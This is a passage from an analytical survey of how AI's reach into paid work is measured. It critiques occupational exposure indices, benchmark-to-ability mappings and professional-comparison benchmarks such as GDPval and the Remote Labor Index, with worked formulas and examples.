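Webb's patent measure doesn't have this problem, since its correlation with cognitive content is only 0.13. But Rai did not test whether it is a good measure of AI exposure, and the low correlation doesn't show that it is, because random numbers would have a low correlation too.

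Parshall and Lopez-Luzuriaga think the problem with exposure ratings is that a single score combines several obstacles. They rate each piece of work from 0 to 4 on three scales: how much reasoning it takes, what physical abilities it requires, and how far professional rules or laws restrict the use of AI. For the reasoning scale, they ask what an instruction manual for the work would look like. At level 1, a complete manual could exist. At level 2, the manual could only give guidelines, so the worker would have to use judgement. At level 3, it could only refer the reader to a specialist.

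One of their examples is the task of diagnosing and repairing heating systems. The diagnosis takes judgement but no physical work, so it gets a 2 for reasoning and a 0 for physical demands. The repair follows a procedure but requires handling objects in unpredictable places, so it gets a 1 for reasoning and a 3 for physical demands. A single score for the whole task can't show that better language models would help with the diagnosis while the repair needs better robots.

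By this method, 40.2% of US working time goes to tasks that need at most level 2 reasoning, involve nothing physical, and face no professional or legal barrier. Professional standards, laws or a requirement for human moral agency block another 19.6%. The level 2 limit looks cautious, because the same paper describes AI's performance on research-level mathematics as consistent with level 3. A reader who disagrees with the limit can at least see which assumption to change. But LLMs made these ratings too, so using three scales doesn't remove the doubts about LLMs as raters.

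### Do the scores predict anything?

The best defence of exposure scores is that they predicted later AI use. Chandar (2025), in *AI and Labor Markets*, points out that the 2023 scores correlate very highly with how people in different occupations used Microsoft's Copilot in 2025.

Claude usage fits less well. Adhikari (2026), in *AI Exposure vs. Realized AI Usage*, compared it with seven exposure measures across 586 occupations. The correlations between rankings were 0.49 to 0.64, but those between actual levels were only 0.22 to 0.36, so no measure explained more than about 13% of the variation in use. Once again the order of occupations is roughly right and the amounts are not. (Anthropic's own observed exposure measure would be a poor check, because it gives a zero to any task that the 2023 labels put in E0, however much people use Claude for it.)

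Chandar also argues that the scores predict employment. In US payroll data, he and his coauthors found that entry-level hiring in exposed jobs fell by 13% relative to hiring in less exposed jobs at the same firm. He reasons that worthless scores, like random numbers, would predict nothing.

That argument rules out random scores, but a more plausible worry is that the scores mostly identify office jobs. They would then predict changes in employment whenever anything affected office jobs. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that something was already affecting those jobs before ChatGPT's release.

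Frank and colleagues used monthly unemployment insurance records to estimate workers' chance of claiming benefits, by occupation and state. The chance is usually lower in exposed occupations. That gap began to shrink in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release in November, after which the chance levelled off in the most exposed occupations. The timing fits the rise in US interest rates, which began in March 2022. Exposure after ChatGPT's release appeared to have a large and highly significant effect, but it explained almost nothing more once the researchers accounted for exposed occupations responding differently to interest rates.

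They also found that before ChatGPT came out, graduates of 2021 and 2022 were already entering highly exposed jobs at lower rates than earlier graduates. After its release, graduates whose courses had covered more exposed tasks found work slightly faster, which would be odd if LLMs had made those skills worthless.

The unemployment records don't settle the matter, because they only distinguish 22 broad groups of occupations and omit the many new graduates who can't claim benefits. Chandar's team compared jobs within the same firm, and got similar results after excluding technology companies and jobs that people could do remotely. They also found the decline in occupations where people use Claude to automate work, but not where they use it mainly as an assistant. A measure that merely identified office jobs would be unlikely to produce that difference. Frank and colleagues report that, in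 payroll data up to mid-2026, employment of exposed workers aged 22 to 25 was about 19% below where it would otherwise have been. But that gap narrows after controlling for education, which points towards a weak market for graduates in general.

Ogut and Yin do not attribute their negative estimates to AI either, because employment in more and less exposed occupations was already following different trends before 2022.

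Even if economists could isolate AI's effect on employment, that effect would be a weak test of a rating of what AI can do, because employment can rise, fall or stay the same when the rating is correct. Suppose AI can halve the time needed for 40% of an occupation's work, and the occupation is rated accordingly. If every firm uses the AI, each unit of output takes 20% less labour. If lower prices then raise demand by 25%, employment doesn't change (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). Employment grows if demand rises by more than that and falls if it rises by less. If no firm adopts the AI, it has no effect on employment.

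A wrong rating can just as easily appear correct when checked against employment data. Employment may fall in an occupation that AI can barely help with, because of interest rates, a tax change or the end of a hiring boom. ChatGPT's release date doesn't help much to separate these causes, since AI's abilities were improving both before and after it. Employment data are useful for learning what is happening to workers, but watching someone try a task with AI is a better way to find out whether AI can make it faster.

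### Labels from 2023

Lund and colleagues trace the outdated 2023 scores through a series of later studies and find that policy research still relies on them, often without the caveats that Eloundou and colleagues attached. When Lund and colleagues wrote, the best models scored about 26% higher than GPT-4 on Epoch AI's index of benchmark performance, though this doesn't mean that AI can speed up 26% more tasks.

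O\*NET has also added, dropped and re-rated tasks in twelve quarterly updates since 2023. Researchers outside the US first have to match American occupations to their own country's, and a Danish study could include only occupations with a clean match.

Re-rating can fix some of this. Raters can imagine a current AI agent instead of a 2023 chatbot, and they can work from the current task list. But if researchers use a new model to do the rating, even a large rise between a 2023 index and a 2026 one could come entirely from the change of rater, given the gap that Yin, Vu and Persico found between models' ratings.

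Researchers could separate the two by having both the old and new raters apply both the old and new descriptions of AI. Comparing the two raters' scores under the same description would show the effect of changing the rater. Comparing one rater's scores under the two descriptions would show how much more the newer AI can do, according to that rater. This requires keeping the old model, so the open-weight models that Mouchel and colleagues used are better suited to it than a company's chatbot, which the company may alter or withdraw.

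Rating tasks again doesn't help with work that is missing from the task list. Eloundou and colleagues warned that their analysis "would largely be invalidated" if tasks don't validly represent how people do their jobs. Lund and colleagues report that the models' ratings in Yin, Vu and Persico's study differed most for supervisors and for occupations that mix cognitive and physical work. Much of a supervisor's job is knowing whom to trust and when to step in, and no task statement describes that well enough for a rater to judge it.

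A newer rater doesn't necessarily have better evidence of whether AI has ever done the task. Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, argue for giving raters outside evidence and rechecking the scores regularly. That is an improvement, but they acknowledge that the news reports behind their later index can be promotional and probably cover some occupations much better than others. Ratings of tasks that no one has written about are still guesses.

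## How are benchmark scores mapped onto occupations?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or exercises with a rule for scoring the answers. AI developers run their models on hundreds of benchmarks, and the results are a public record of what AI has done. These results could therefore replace some of the guesswork in exposure ratings. But few benchmarks resemble the work people do in their jobs. Some, for example, test playing Go or naming the objects in photographs, which very few people are paid to do.

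Researchers usually map benchmark scores onto occupations through human abilities, such as reading comprehension or deductive reasoning. They first judge which abilities each benchmark requires, then look up how much each occupation needs those abilities. This lets them score work that no benchmark covers. They reason that if a model does well on comprehension tests, that should matter for answering e-mails and advising customers, even if nobody has tested the model on either task.

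### The Felten index

Felten, Raj and Seamans used this approach in *A Method to Link Advances in Artificial Intelligence to Occupational Abilities* (2018) to estimate which occupations AI had affected most between 2010 and 2015. The widely cited version of their index comes from their later article, *Occupational, industry, and geographic exposure to artificial intelligence* (2021). This version starts from ten applications of AI, including translation, speech recognition, image recognition, language modelling and strategy games. O\*NET describes every occupation by 52 abilities, from oral expression to arm-hand steadiness. Crowd workers judged how closely each application relates to each ability, which gave a number *x* between 0 and 1 for every pair.

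The exposure of ability *j* is the sum of its ten numbers:

Aⱼ = x₁ⱼ + x₂ⱼ + … + x₁₀ⱼ

The exposure of occupation *k* is an average of these sums, weighted by O\*NET's ratings of how important each ability is in the occupation (I) and what level of it the work requires (L):

exposureₖ = Σⱼ (Aⱼ × Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ) / Σⱼ (Lⱼₖ × Iⱼₖ)

Dividing by the total weight changes some occupations' scores considerably. Without it, surgeons and physicists score almost the same, at 3.28 and 3.14 standard deviations above the mean. With it, surgeons fall to slightly below average because they need dexterity, stamina and good eyesight as well as reasoning. Physicists, who rely mainly on cognitive abilities, remain 1.35 standard deviations above average. Finally, Felten and colleagues rescaled the results to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across 774 occupations.

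Neither formula contains a benchmark score. The 2018 version used measured progress, but the researchers wanted the 2021 index to be forward-looking, so they used progress only to choose the ten applications and then weighted them all equally.

After the release of ChatGPT, Felten, Raj and Seamans (2023), in *How will Language Modelers like ChatGPT Affect Occupations and Industries?*, recalculated the index using only language modelling, one of its ten applications. Telemarketers replaced genetic counsellors at the top, but the new scores correlated with the old ones at 0.979, because all ten applications relate most strongly to cognitive abilities. The order of occupations therefore depends much more on what the jobs require than on what AI can do, which fits Rai's finding that the index closely tracks the cognitive content of jobs.

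### From 59 tasks to 328 benchmarks

Tolan, Pesole and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the occupational impact of AI*, linked 328 individual benchmarks to 59 generic work tasks, such as "calculate prices, costs or budgets", through 14 cognitive abilities. These abilities include navigation, communication, planning, and quantitative and logical reasoning. They used two worker surveys, one European and one international, and O\*NET to measure how much each of 119 occupations involves these tasks.

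Six annotators marked which abilities each task absolutely requires, and a mark counted if at least two of them made it. Calculating prices needs only quantitative and logical reasoning by this rule, while resolving conflicts and negotiating needs seven abilities. AI researchers did the same for the benchmarks. The final score is:

exposure of an occupation = Σ (ability's share of the occupation's needs × ability's share of AI research activity)

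An occupation's shares add up to 1, so the size of each share depends on what else the job requires. Visual processing, for example, gets a larger share for someone who classifies offensive images than for a surgeon, who combines it with many other abilities.

The second factor is research activity, because Tolan and colleagues decided against using benchmark scores. They saw no sound way to compare a five-point gain on an image test with a five-point gain on a translation test, especially as progress tends to come in jumps. Instead, they counted the news items, papers and other documents that mention each benchmark. These counts can be compared across benchmarks, but they measure attention rather than performance. As they acknowledge, researchers lose interest in problems that AI has already solved, so an ability could appear less exposed once AI has mastered it.

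Using activity data from 2018, before modern chatbots, they found that office clerks, doctors and teachers were more exposed to AI than cleaners, waiters and shop assistants. They also found almost no research activity on social interaction or on metacognition, the ability to judge what one knows.

### A worked example

A made-up example with two benchmarks, two abilities and two occupations illustrates the method's output. AI scores 90% on a reading test and 40% on a scheduling test. The first two rows of the table show how closely each test is related to each ability, and the last two show the weight of each ability in each occupation (level times importance).

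| | Comprehension | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Reading test (AI scores 90%) | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Scheduling test (AI scores 40%) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Proofreader | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Event planner | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The 2021 Felten formula does not use the benchmark scores. Comprehension gets 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1 and planning gets 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8. The proofreader's exposure is (0.6 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 0.8) / 0.8 = 1.025, and the event planner's is 0.875. These exposures are not shares of work, because a share can't be more than 1.

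To include the benchmark results, the method multiplies each relatedness number by the AI's score on that benchmark and adds the products for each ability. Comprehension becomes 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.84, and planning becomes 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.42. The proofreader's score is now 0.735 and the event planner's is 0.525.

These results depend on how high the crowd workers' relatedness ratings were, so 0.735 doesn't mean that AI can do 73.5% of proofreading. If the workers had given every pair half the relatedness, the results would be about 0.37 and 0.26 for the same AI and the same jobs. Only the order of the two results and the ratio between them would stay the same.

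Rescaling the scores to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 removes even more information. The proofreader gets +1 and the event planner gets −1, and neither value would change if the AI's scores on both tests fell by half. With 774 occupations, multiplying all the raw scores by the same number still leaves the rescaled ones unchanged, so an index in this form can't show that AI has become better at everything.

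### What it would take to get a percentage

The relatedness numbers would first have to be shares that add up to 1 for each ability, so that the tests linked to an ability jointly cover it. Dividing each number by its column total forces them to add up, and gives the proofreader 70% and the event planner 58%. These figures are average test scores, not percentages of work.

Treating a test score as a share of work assumes that a high score means the same for a machine as for a person. Someone who does very well in a reading exam can probably also make sense of a contract or an angry letter, because these abilities tend to go together in people, but they may not in AI. A chess program can beat every human player and still be unable to plan anything except chess moves. Tolan and colleagues argue that AI needs memory, learning and planning to do well at games such as chess and poker, and that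 these abilities are useful at work. Yet they also point out that the easiest way to do well on a benchmark is often to build a system specialised for it. Today's LLMs are far more general than game-playing programs, so the assumption is more reasonable now than it was in 2021, but nobody has shown that it holds for all the abilities in these indices.

The formula also gives an ability more weight when a job requires a higher level of it, so a job that requires very advanced deductive reasoning counts as *more* exposed to AI that can reason. An estimate of the share of work that AI can do should instead treat the required level as the minimum that the AI must reach.

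Finally, averaging lets strength in one ability make up for weakness in another. Suppose a task needs comprehension and planning equally, and AI succeeds at comprehension 90% of the time and at planning 40% of the time. The average is 65%. But if the task fails whenever either part fails, and the failures are independent, AI completes it only 36% of the time (0.9 × 0.4).

People who build these indices don't generally claim to have met these conditions. Tolan and colleagues state that their score is not a percentage and can only rank occupations. Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026) say the same about their score in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, which adapts the Felten method to robots.

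Sartor and colleagues also checked the language-modelling index against tests of real AI output. For each of 22 job families, they multiplied the share of tasks that had passed Mertens and colleagues' time-saving screen by the share of AI outputs that were usable without edits. In law, for example, 85% of tasks passed the screen and about half of the outputs were usable, so LLMs could complete about 42% of legal tasks. These estimates ranged from 12% in construction to 52% in computing and mathematics, and they ranked the job families much as the index did, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings.

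This agreement supports the ranking less than it seems to, because the share of tasks passing the screen varied fivefold between families, while the share of usable outputs varied far less. The index therefore agrees mostly with GPT-4's screening of which tasks suit an LLM. The test results made the clearest difference for law, which ranks second among the 22 families on the index but tenth on the tests.

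### Using the scores themselves

Cantarella, Molinari and Strozzi (2026), in *Becoming The Man Without Qualities?*, built an index from scores on 383 LLM benchmarks. For each year from 2023 to 2025, they took the best score each company's models had achieved on each benchmark and averaged these scores across companies. They then used a text-matching model to link each benchmark to the abilities, skills and areas of knowledge whose O\*NET definitions were similar to its description. The exposure of an ability is the average score on the benchmarks linked to it. They weighted these averages by importance in each occupation and scaled the results from 0 to 1.

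Deductive reasoning had the highest exposure score, at 0.691. Chemistry scored 0.002, about the same as muscular strength. LLMs can answer many chemistry questions, so chemistry's low score probably reflects how the descriptions matched, or how few jobs need chemistry, rather than a weakness of AI.

Mathematicians scored 1, the top of the scale, and textile pressers scored 0, the bottom. A score of 1 doesn't mean that AI can do all of a mathematician's work, and the average of 0.35 doesn't mean that it can do 35% of everyone's work.

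Cantarella and colleagues made a second index by counting AI-related publications, much as Tolan's team had done. Its most exposed capability was stamina. The two indices correlated at only 0.243 for single capabilities within occupations but at 0.786 for whole occupations, and mathematicians again came first. Because two indices can differ widely on which abilities AI affects and still rank occupations similarly, a plausible ranking is weak evidence that an index has measured AI correctly.

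### Writing the tests from O\*NET tasks

Researchers can also skip abilities and build benchmarks directly from task statements. In *The Open Source Economic Index of AI Adoption and Capability*, Somerstep, Guha and colleagues (2026) matched O\*NET tasks with software tools that an AI agent can operate. An LLM then wrote realistic workplace requests, each combining three tasks, along with an answer key of the tool calls the agent should make (single instructions to software, such as a database search). This produced almost 5,000 scenarios covering 130 tasks in nine occupations.

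The model they tested, Kimi-k2.5, made about 60% of the required tool calls correctly. It did better at following the intended sequence of steps, averaging 4.08 out of 5. When a simulated user helped, it completed more of the workflow but made more tool-call mistakes and more claims that the tools' output didn't support.

The 60% isn't a share of work either. If a request needs three correct calls and the mistakes are independent, the agent gets all three right only 22% of the time (0.6³), though some wrong calls may do no harm. The set-up was also fairly self-contained, since Kimi-k2.5 wrote the scenarios and simulated the tools and the user, and an LLM did the grading. Somerstep and colleagues could only include tasks they found a suitable tool for, and the available tools covered at most a third of the kinds of software that O\*NET lists. They also picked occupations that often appear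 in chatbot conversations, where AI is presumably more useful than average.

The other half of the project measures adoption by linking about 790,000 work-related ChatGPT conversations from a public dataset to O\*NET tasks. Only 0.4% of occupations showed AI use in at least three quarters of their tasks, compared with about 4% in an earlier Anthropic study of Claude. The public dataset is smaller and includes conversations with models as old as GPT-3.5, so it probably understates current use.

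### The Iceberg Index and its 12%

The best-known recent figure of this kind comes from *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025), a project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *The Iceberg Index* divided the work of 923 occupations into more than 32,000 skills and sorted over 13,000 AI tools by the same skills. It counts a skill as automatable if there are tools that an LLM could use to perform it. The wage value of these skills came to 11.7% of US wages, or about $1.2 trillion. For technology occupations, where AI adoption is most visible, the figure was 2.2%.

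Project Iceberg's FAQ, *The Iceberg Index*, explains that a score of 12% refers to skills representing 12% of wage value, "not 12% of jobs", and that the index doesn't model economic incentives. Fortune (2025) was therefore wrong to cover the study under a headline about AI replacing nearly 12% of the US workforce, and to report that the research focused on work AI can do at a competitive cost. The study's 11.7% figure is a share of all wages, including pay for physical work, although the index leaves out robots. It would be higher as a share of wages for cognitive work alone.

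Chopra and colleagues describe the index as both an upper bound and a conservative estimate. The index assumes that a skill AI has shown in one occupation carries over to all others, which could make the estimate too high. It also excludes what the newest models can do until someone has built it into a product, which could make the estimate too low. The true share could therefore be above or below 11.7%.

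Their two validation tests provide little evidence about that. The first showed that workers often move between occupations with similar skills, which supports the list of skills but has nothing to do with AI. In the second, the researchers sorted US states into three groups by exposure and again by Claude usage, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. About a third would match by chance, so the association is real. But this test used the 2.2% measure for technology occupations, and rankings of states couldn't confirm the size of either percentage.

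### What the benchmarks leave out

Any estimate built on benchmarks also depends on which work the benchmarks cover. *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?* (Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues, 2026) examined 43 benchmarks for AI agents, with 72,342 test tasks. GPT-5 matched a sample of about 10,000 of these tasks to two lists based on O\*NET: one of work domains, such as law or sales, and one of skills, such as getting information or coordinating others. Together the benchmarks covered 56.5% of the domains and 85.4% of the skills.

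These figures make coverage look broader than it is, because a domain or skill counts as covered if even one test task matches it. They appear to correspond to 13 of 23 job families and 35 of 41 work activities. GDPval had the widest coverage of any single benchmark, although it has only 220 test tasks in this comparison.

Most benchmarking effort goes into computing and mathematics, which has 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the matches between test tasks and domains, and law for 0.3%, even though Wang and colleagues classify 88% of management tasks and 70% of legal tasks as digital. They suggest that benchmark builders prefer work that is easy to describe in a prompt and easy to check. A program can be checked by running tests, but it may take years to find out whether a manager made a good decision.

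The imbalance makes an average benchmark score a poor guide to the whole economy. Suppose 80% of test tasks are in computing, where AI passes 80% of the time, and it passes 30% of the rest. Its overall pass rate is 70%. If computing is weighted at its 7.6% of employment instead, the figure drops to 34%. (For cognitive work alone the drop would be smaller, since computing makes up more of it.)

Weighting helps only in domains with enough benchmark results. The 0.3% for law amounts to fewer than 60 matches, which are not a random sample of legal work. Even if they were, a pass rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. In domains with no test tasks, the success rate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If such domains held 30% of employment, the possible values for the economy-wide share would span 30 percentage points, even if the benchmarks measured every other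 domain perfectly.

The error probably makes the estimates too high, because developers can most easily train AI on work that is easy to check. The low share of usable legal outputs in tests by Mertens and colleagues fits this, but it is weak evidence because it covers only one field.

Mapping scores through abilities can make up for missing domain benchmarks only if performance on a skill in one domain carries over to others. Benchmarks cover a much larger share of the skills than of the domains, but a skill counts as covered no matter where it was tested. "Getting information", for example, includes both an agent finding a fact in a code repository and a lawyer drawing one out of a nervous client. The missing legal benchmarks would have tested whether performance on the first task carries over to the second.

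## How much paid work passes when AI output is compared with a professional's?

A more direct way to measure AI's ability is to give it paid work and compare the result with a professional's. OpenAI's GDPval does this, and so does the Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI. GPT-5.5 scored 84.9% on GDPval and 6.3% on the Remote Labor Index, and the gap seems to come mostly from the kind of work in each test.

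### How OpenAI built GDPval

*GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues) covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. From each sector, it includes the five or so mainly digital occupations with the highest total wages. GPT-4o classified every O\*NET task as digital or not, and an occupation counted as mainly digital if at least 60% of its tasks were digital, weighted by relevance, importance and frequency.

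Workers in the resulting 44 occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. An occupation's total wages depend on the number of workers as well as their pay, so the list isn't limited to highly paid professions. It includes social workers, concierges and supervisors of police and detectives.

OpenAI then recruited people with at least four years of experience in these occupations, and an average of 14, to write test tasks based on their own work. Each test task has a request, a deliverable that the professional made, and often reference files. In one example from Brand and Burnham, an account manager at a medical equipment manufacturer must prepare a quote from a price spreadsheet, following World Health Organization standards that they have to look up. In another, an audio technician draws a one-page stage plan for a touring band. There are 1,320 test tasks, 30 per occupation, and each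 takes a professional about seven hours on average.

The GDPval paper's published comparisons with professionals use 220 tasks, five per occupation. A grader from the same occupation saw the request and the unlabelled deliverables, then decided which was better or called a tie. Each model attempted every task three times and three people graded each attempt, giving nine comparisons per task for each model. A comparison took over an hour on average. Graders could sometimes guess which deliverable came from an AI, because OpenAI's models used a lot of em dashes and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

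In September 2025 Claude Opus 4.1 was the best model, winning or tying 47.6% of comparisons with professionals' work. GPT-4o, released more than a year earlier, scored 13.7%, according to BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT 5 stacks up to humans*. By February 2026 the top score was 74%. In April, OpenAI reported 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### A second professional would not score 100%

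A rate of 84.9% means that graders preferred the professional's work in 15.1% of comparisons. A human who could do all of the work would probably score below 84.9%, so the rate doesn't measure the share of the work that AI can do.

Suppose graders compare two equally good professionals, call a tie in a share *t* of cases, and split the rest evenly. Each professional's win-or-tie rate is then:

t + (1 − t) / 2 = (1 + t) / 2

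GPT-5.2, at its highest reasoning setting, won 50% of comparisons and tied 21%, for a combined rate of 71%. If two equally good professionals also tied 21% of the time, each would win or tie 60.5% of comparisons, so the model was already above parity. Beyond parity, the rate mostly measures how often AI beats the professional, and it can keep rising without AI becoming able to do anything new. A deliverable that loses may also still be usable.

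The headline figure also depends on whether ties count. Epoch AI's chart of GDPval results shows wins without ties by default. GPT-5.2 Pro's 74% consisted of 60% wins and 14% ties, so the same performance could appear as 60% or 74%.

The graders' choices are also partly a matter of taste, since two human graders agreed only 71% of the time. Models did worse on plain text than on some other formats, and The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) suggests that graders may prefer neat layout even when the content is no better. That is plausible, but Patwardhan and colleagues point out that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations and involve different kinds of work. Separating the two explanations would require giving graders the same content with and without the formatting.

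### Why GDPval-AA is only a ranking

Expert grading is slow and expensive. For models released since April 2026, results are more readily available from GDPval-AA, in which the testing company Artificial Analysis runs many models on OpenAI's dataset. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranks Claude Opus 5.5 first with a score of 1866, ahead of the newer Claude Fable 5.2 with 1830.

These are Elo ratings, a system from chess that rates players by their results against one another. According to Brand and Burnham, the version of GDPval-AA that they reviewed used Gemini 3 Pro to compare one model's deliverable with another's, and no professional's work took part. On the standard Elo scale, a model rated R₁ should beat a model rated R₂ with probability:

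1 / (1 + 10^((R₂ − R₁) / 400))

Artificial Analysis sets the rating of one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, at 1600. By this formula, Claude Opus 5.5 would beat it about 82% of the time. The ratings would be the same whether both models were much worse than a professional or much better. If every model improved equally, no rating would change.

A rating can also fall for reasons other than ability. Artificial Analysis (2026) rated GPT-6 Astra about 45 points below the older GPT-5.6 Sol, which means GPT-6 Astra would be expected to win about 44% of comparisons between them. GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per test task and GPT-5.6 Sol took 45, so GPT-6 Astra may have rated lower because it did less work on each task.

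### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index uses work that clients had already bought. Scale AI explains that freelance projects come with a clear brief, a price and a deliverable, which makes it easier to see what an agent can do on its own.

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* uses projects supplied by 358 freelancers on Upwork. The designers started with 550 projects and kept 240 that were complete, reproducible and of professional quality. These come from 23 of Upwork's 64 categories of work. The index excludes physical labour, work that requires direct contact with the client, such as tutoring, and work whose success takes a long time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200.

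Three reviewers compare the AI's deliverable with the freelancer's on each project, and the majority decides whether the AI's work passes. To pass, it must satisfy the brief at least as well as the freelancer's, so that a reasonable client would accept it.

Scale Labs reports that reviewers agreed 94.4% of the time, but this doesn't show that they are more reliable than GDPval's reviewers. Almost every project failed when the index launched, and two reviewers who each passed a random 3% of projects would have agreed about 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²), because both would have failed nearly everything.

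The automation rate has risen quickly from a very low start:

| Agent | Automation rate | Projects passed, out of 240 |
|---|---|---|
| Manus (best at launch, October 2025) | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.75% | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.17% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |

Fable 5 initially passed 16.1% of the projects it was evaluated on, which corresponds to 35 out of 218. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* explains that the team could evaluate only those 218 before the US government restricted access to the model. If the model had failed all 22 remaining projects, its rate would have been 14.6%. The Center for AI Safety now gives 15.8%.

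Even if the 240 projects were a random sample of similar projects, 38 passes (15.8%) would be compatible with a true pass rate of about 12% to 21%. The leaderboard also has no results for newer models such as Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, so 15.8% may well be too low for the best AI at the end of 2026.

The team tried to replace its human reviewers with an AI judge to make testing new models cheaper. They adjusted the judge until it passed about as many of the older models' projects as the reviewers did. It then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with the reviewers' 6.25%, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with their 8.33%. The judge still ranked the models almost correctly. This is another reason to treat AI-judged tests as rankings. Even if Artificial Analysis added the professionals' deliverables to GDPval-AA, its judge might rank the models correctly but be far off on their share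 of wins.

As with GDPval, a second freelancer would sometimes produce something worse than the original deliverable, so human reviews are an imperfect guide to what share of work AI can do. The leaderboard doesn't include an automation rate for people, so it's unclear how far below 100% a competent human would score.

### Why the two tests disagree

Brand and Burnham's February 2026 review for Epoch AI also covers APEX-Agents, a test by the company Mercor. Its tasks come from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. The scores in this table are the best at the time of the review:

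| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | 1,320 test tasks | 240 projects | 480 test tasks |
| Source | Professionals wrote them | Freelancers had sold them | Professionals wrote them, with changes to make them harder for AI |
| Typical output | Office documents | Video, design, 3D models | Short text answers |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours | 2 hours |
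| Judge | Experts | Trained reviewers | An LLM |
| Standard | At least as good as a professional's | At least as good as the freelancer's, and acceptable to a client | A list of facts the answer should contain |
| Best score | 74% | 4% | 30% |

The benchmarks sample work differently. GDPval chose occupations by their place in the US economy, then asked people in them for typical work. The Remote Labor Index covers what clients buy on one website, and only the part that reviewers can judge by looking or listening. The Brand and Burnham review gives this as the reason the index is mostly multimedia work. APEX-Agents used LLMs to make its tasks harder, so a score of 30% probably understates how well AI would do on a random selection of bankers' and lawyers' tasks of this type.

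The same model could score 85% on GDPval and 6% on the Remote Labor Index because the two benchmarks test different kinds of work. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* also attributes the difference in scores to the content and context of the tasks.

The evidence only weakly supports project length as the reason for the low scores on the Remote Labor Index. Its projects take people about four times as long on average as GDPval's test tasks, but a few long projects pull up that average, and half took 11.5 hours or less. APEX-Agents has the shortest test tasks of the three benchmarks, yet its best score was well below GDPval's. Most importantly, the Center for AI Safety found that success rates within the Remote Labor Index did not fall as projects got longer. The models could not do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but finished some long coding and digital art projects in minutes.

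**File formats and media** probably explain much of the gap between the GDPval and Remote Labor Index results. GDPval mostly requires documents, spreadsheets and presentations, which a model can create by writing text or code. For the Remote Labor Index, an agent might have to animate an advertisement in time with a voice-over, or model a ring in 3D and make realistic pictures of it. When the Remote Labor Index launched, the few successes were concentrated in audio, image generation, report writing and data retrieval, and the last two are close to what GDPval tests.

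In one floor-plan project, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, made with an image generator, but the 3D model that the picture supposedly showed was malformed. A reviewer had to open the model to notice. Pass rates for each file type would show how much of the gap is due to media files, but the leaderboard has only one overall rate per agent.

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index both give credit for work that is as good as a professional's, so their standards are closer than their scores suggest. GDPval's graders don't know which deliverable is the human's, but reviewers for the Remote Labor Index know they are comparing an AI "alternative" with a human "reference", which could make them stricter with the AI. They also have to consider whether a client would accept the work, so a defect that would only count against a deliverable in GDPval could be enough to fail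 it in the Remote Labor Index.

Changing the bar could still alter either percentage a good deal, as it did when Mertens and colleagues applied different bars to the same LLM output. The best way to measure the effect here would be to regrade GDPval's deliverables under the Remote Labor Index's rules, but nobody has published results from doing so. The difference in bars seems unlikely to explain most of the gap between 84.9% and 6.3%, because many of the Remote Labor Index failures were obvious. In an analysis of failed projects, 35.7% were incomplete and 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files.

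**Tools.** OpenAI gave its own models web search and the ability to run code, which is enough for most office documents. Agents on the Remote Labor Index initially had worse tools, and their projects were harder. They had one hour per project, a budget of $30 and little relevant software. Photoshop and the design program Fusion 360 don't run on the Linux desktop that some of the agents used. Others had to make videos with Google's Veo 3, which often got on-screen text wrong.

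The team later installed more software and allowed much more time, but Opus 4.5 still scored only 3.75% with those improvements. For the 2026 results, they also added a second agent that criticises each deliverable the way a demanding client would, after which the first agent revises it. The Center for AI Safety found that this helped, without saying by how much. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 had a critic too and did far less well than Fable 5, so most of Fable 5's lead probably comes from the model itself. (Its budget of $150 per project, three times the others', may have helped, though Fable 5 also costs more to run.)

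Better instructions also raise scores on GDPval. When OpenAI told GPT-5 to check its work carefully and let it choose the best of four attempts, its win rate rose by about five percentage points. That gain is far too small to explain why the two tests give different results.

### The work behind each percentage

Each score describes only work like the work in the test:

- GPT-5.5's 84.9% on GDPval applies to well-specified digital assignments, with the relevant context supplied, in 44 occupations. Every occupation counts equally, however many people work in it.
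- Fable 5's 15.8% applies to self-contained freelance projects in 23 Upwork categories, mostly with visual or audio output, that need no conversation with the client.
- The 30% on APEX-Agents applies to difficult assignments of about two hours in three professions, with the necessary files somewhere in the agent's folders.

None of these benchmarks is a random sample, even of the kind of work it covers. GDPval's tasks are ones that professionals considered representative and could turn into a file. The freelancers who supplied old projects for the Remote Labor Index received an average of $41 for each, and they may have offered the ones that were easiest to share.

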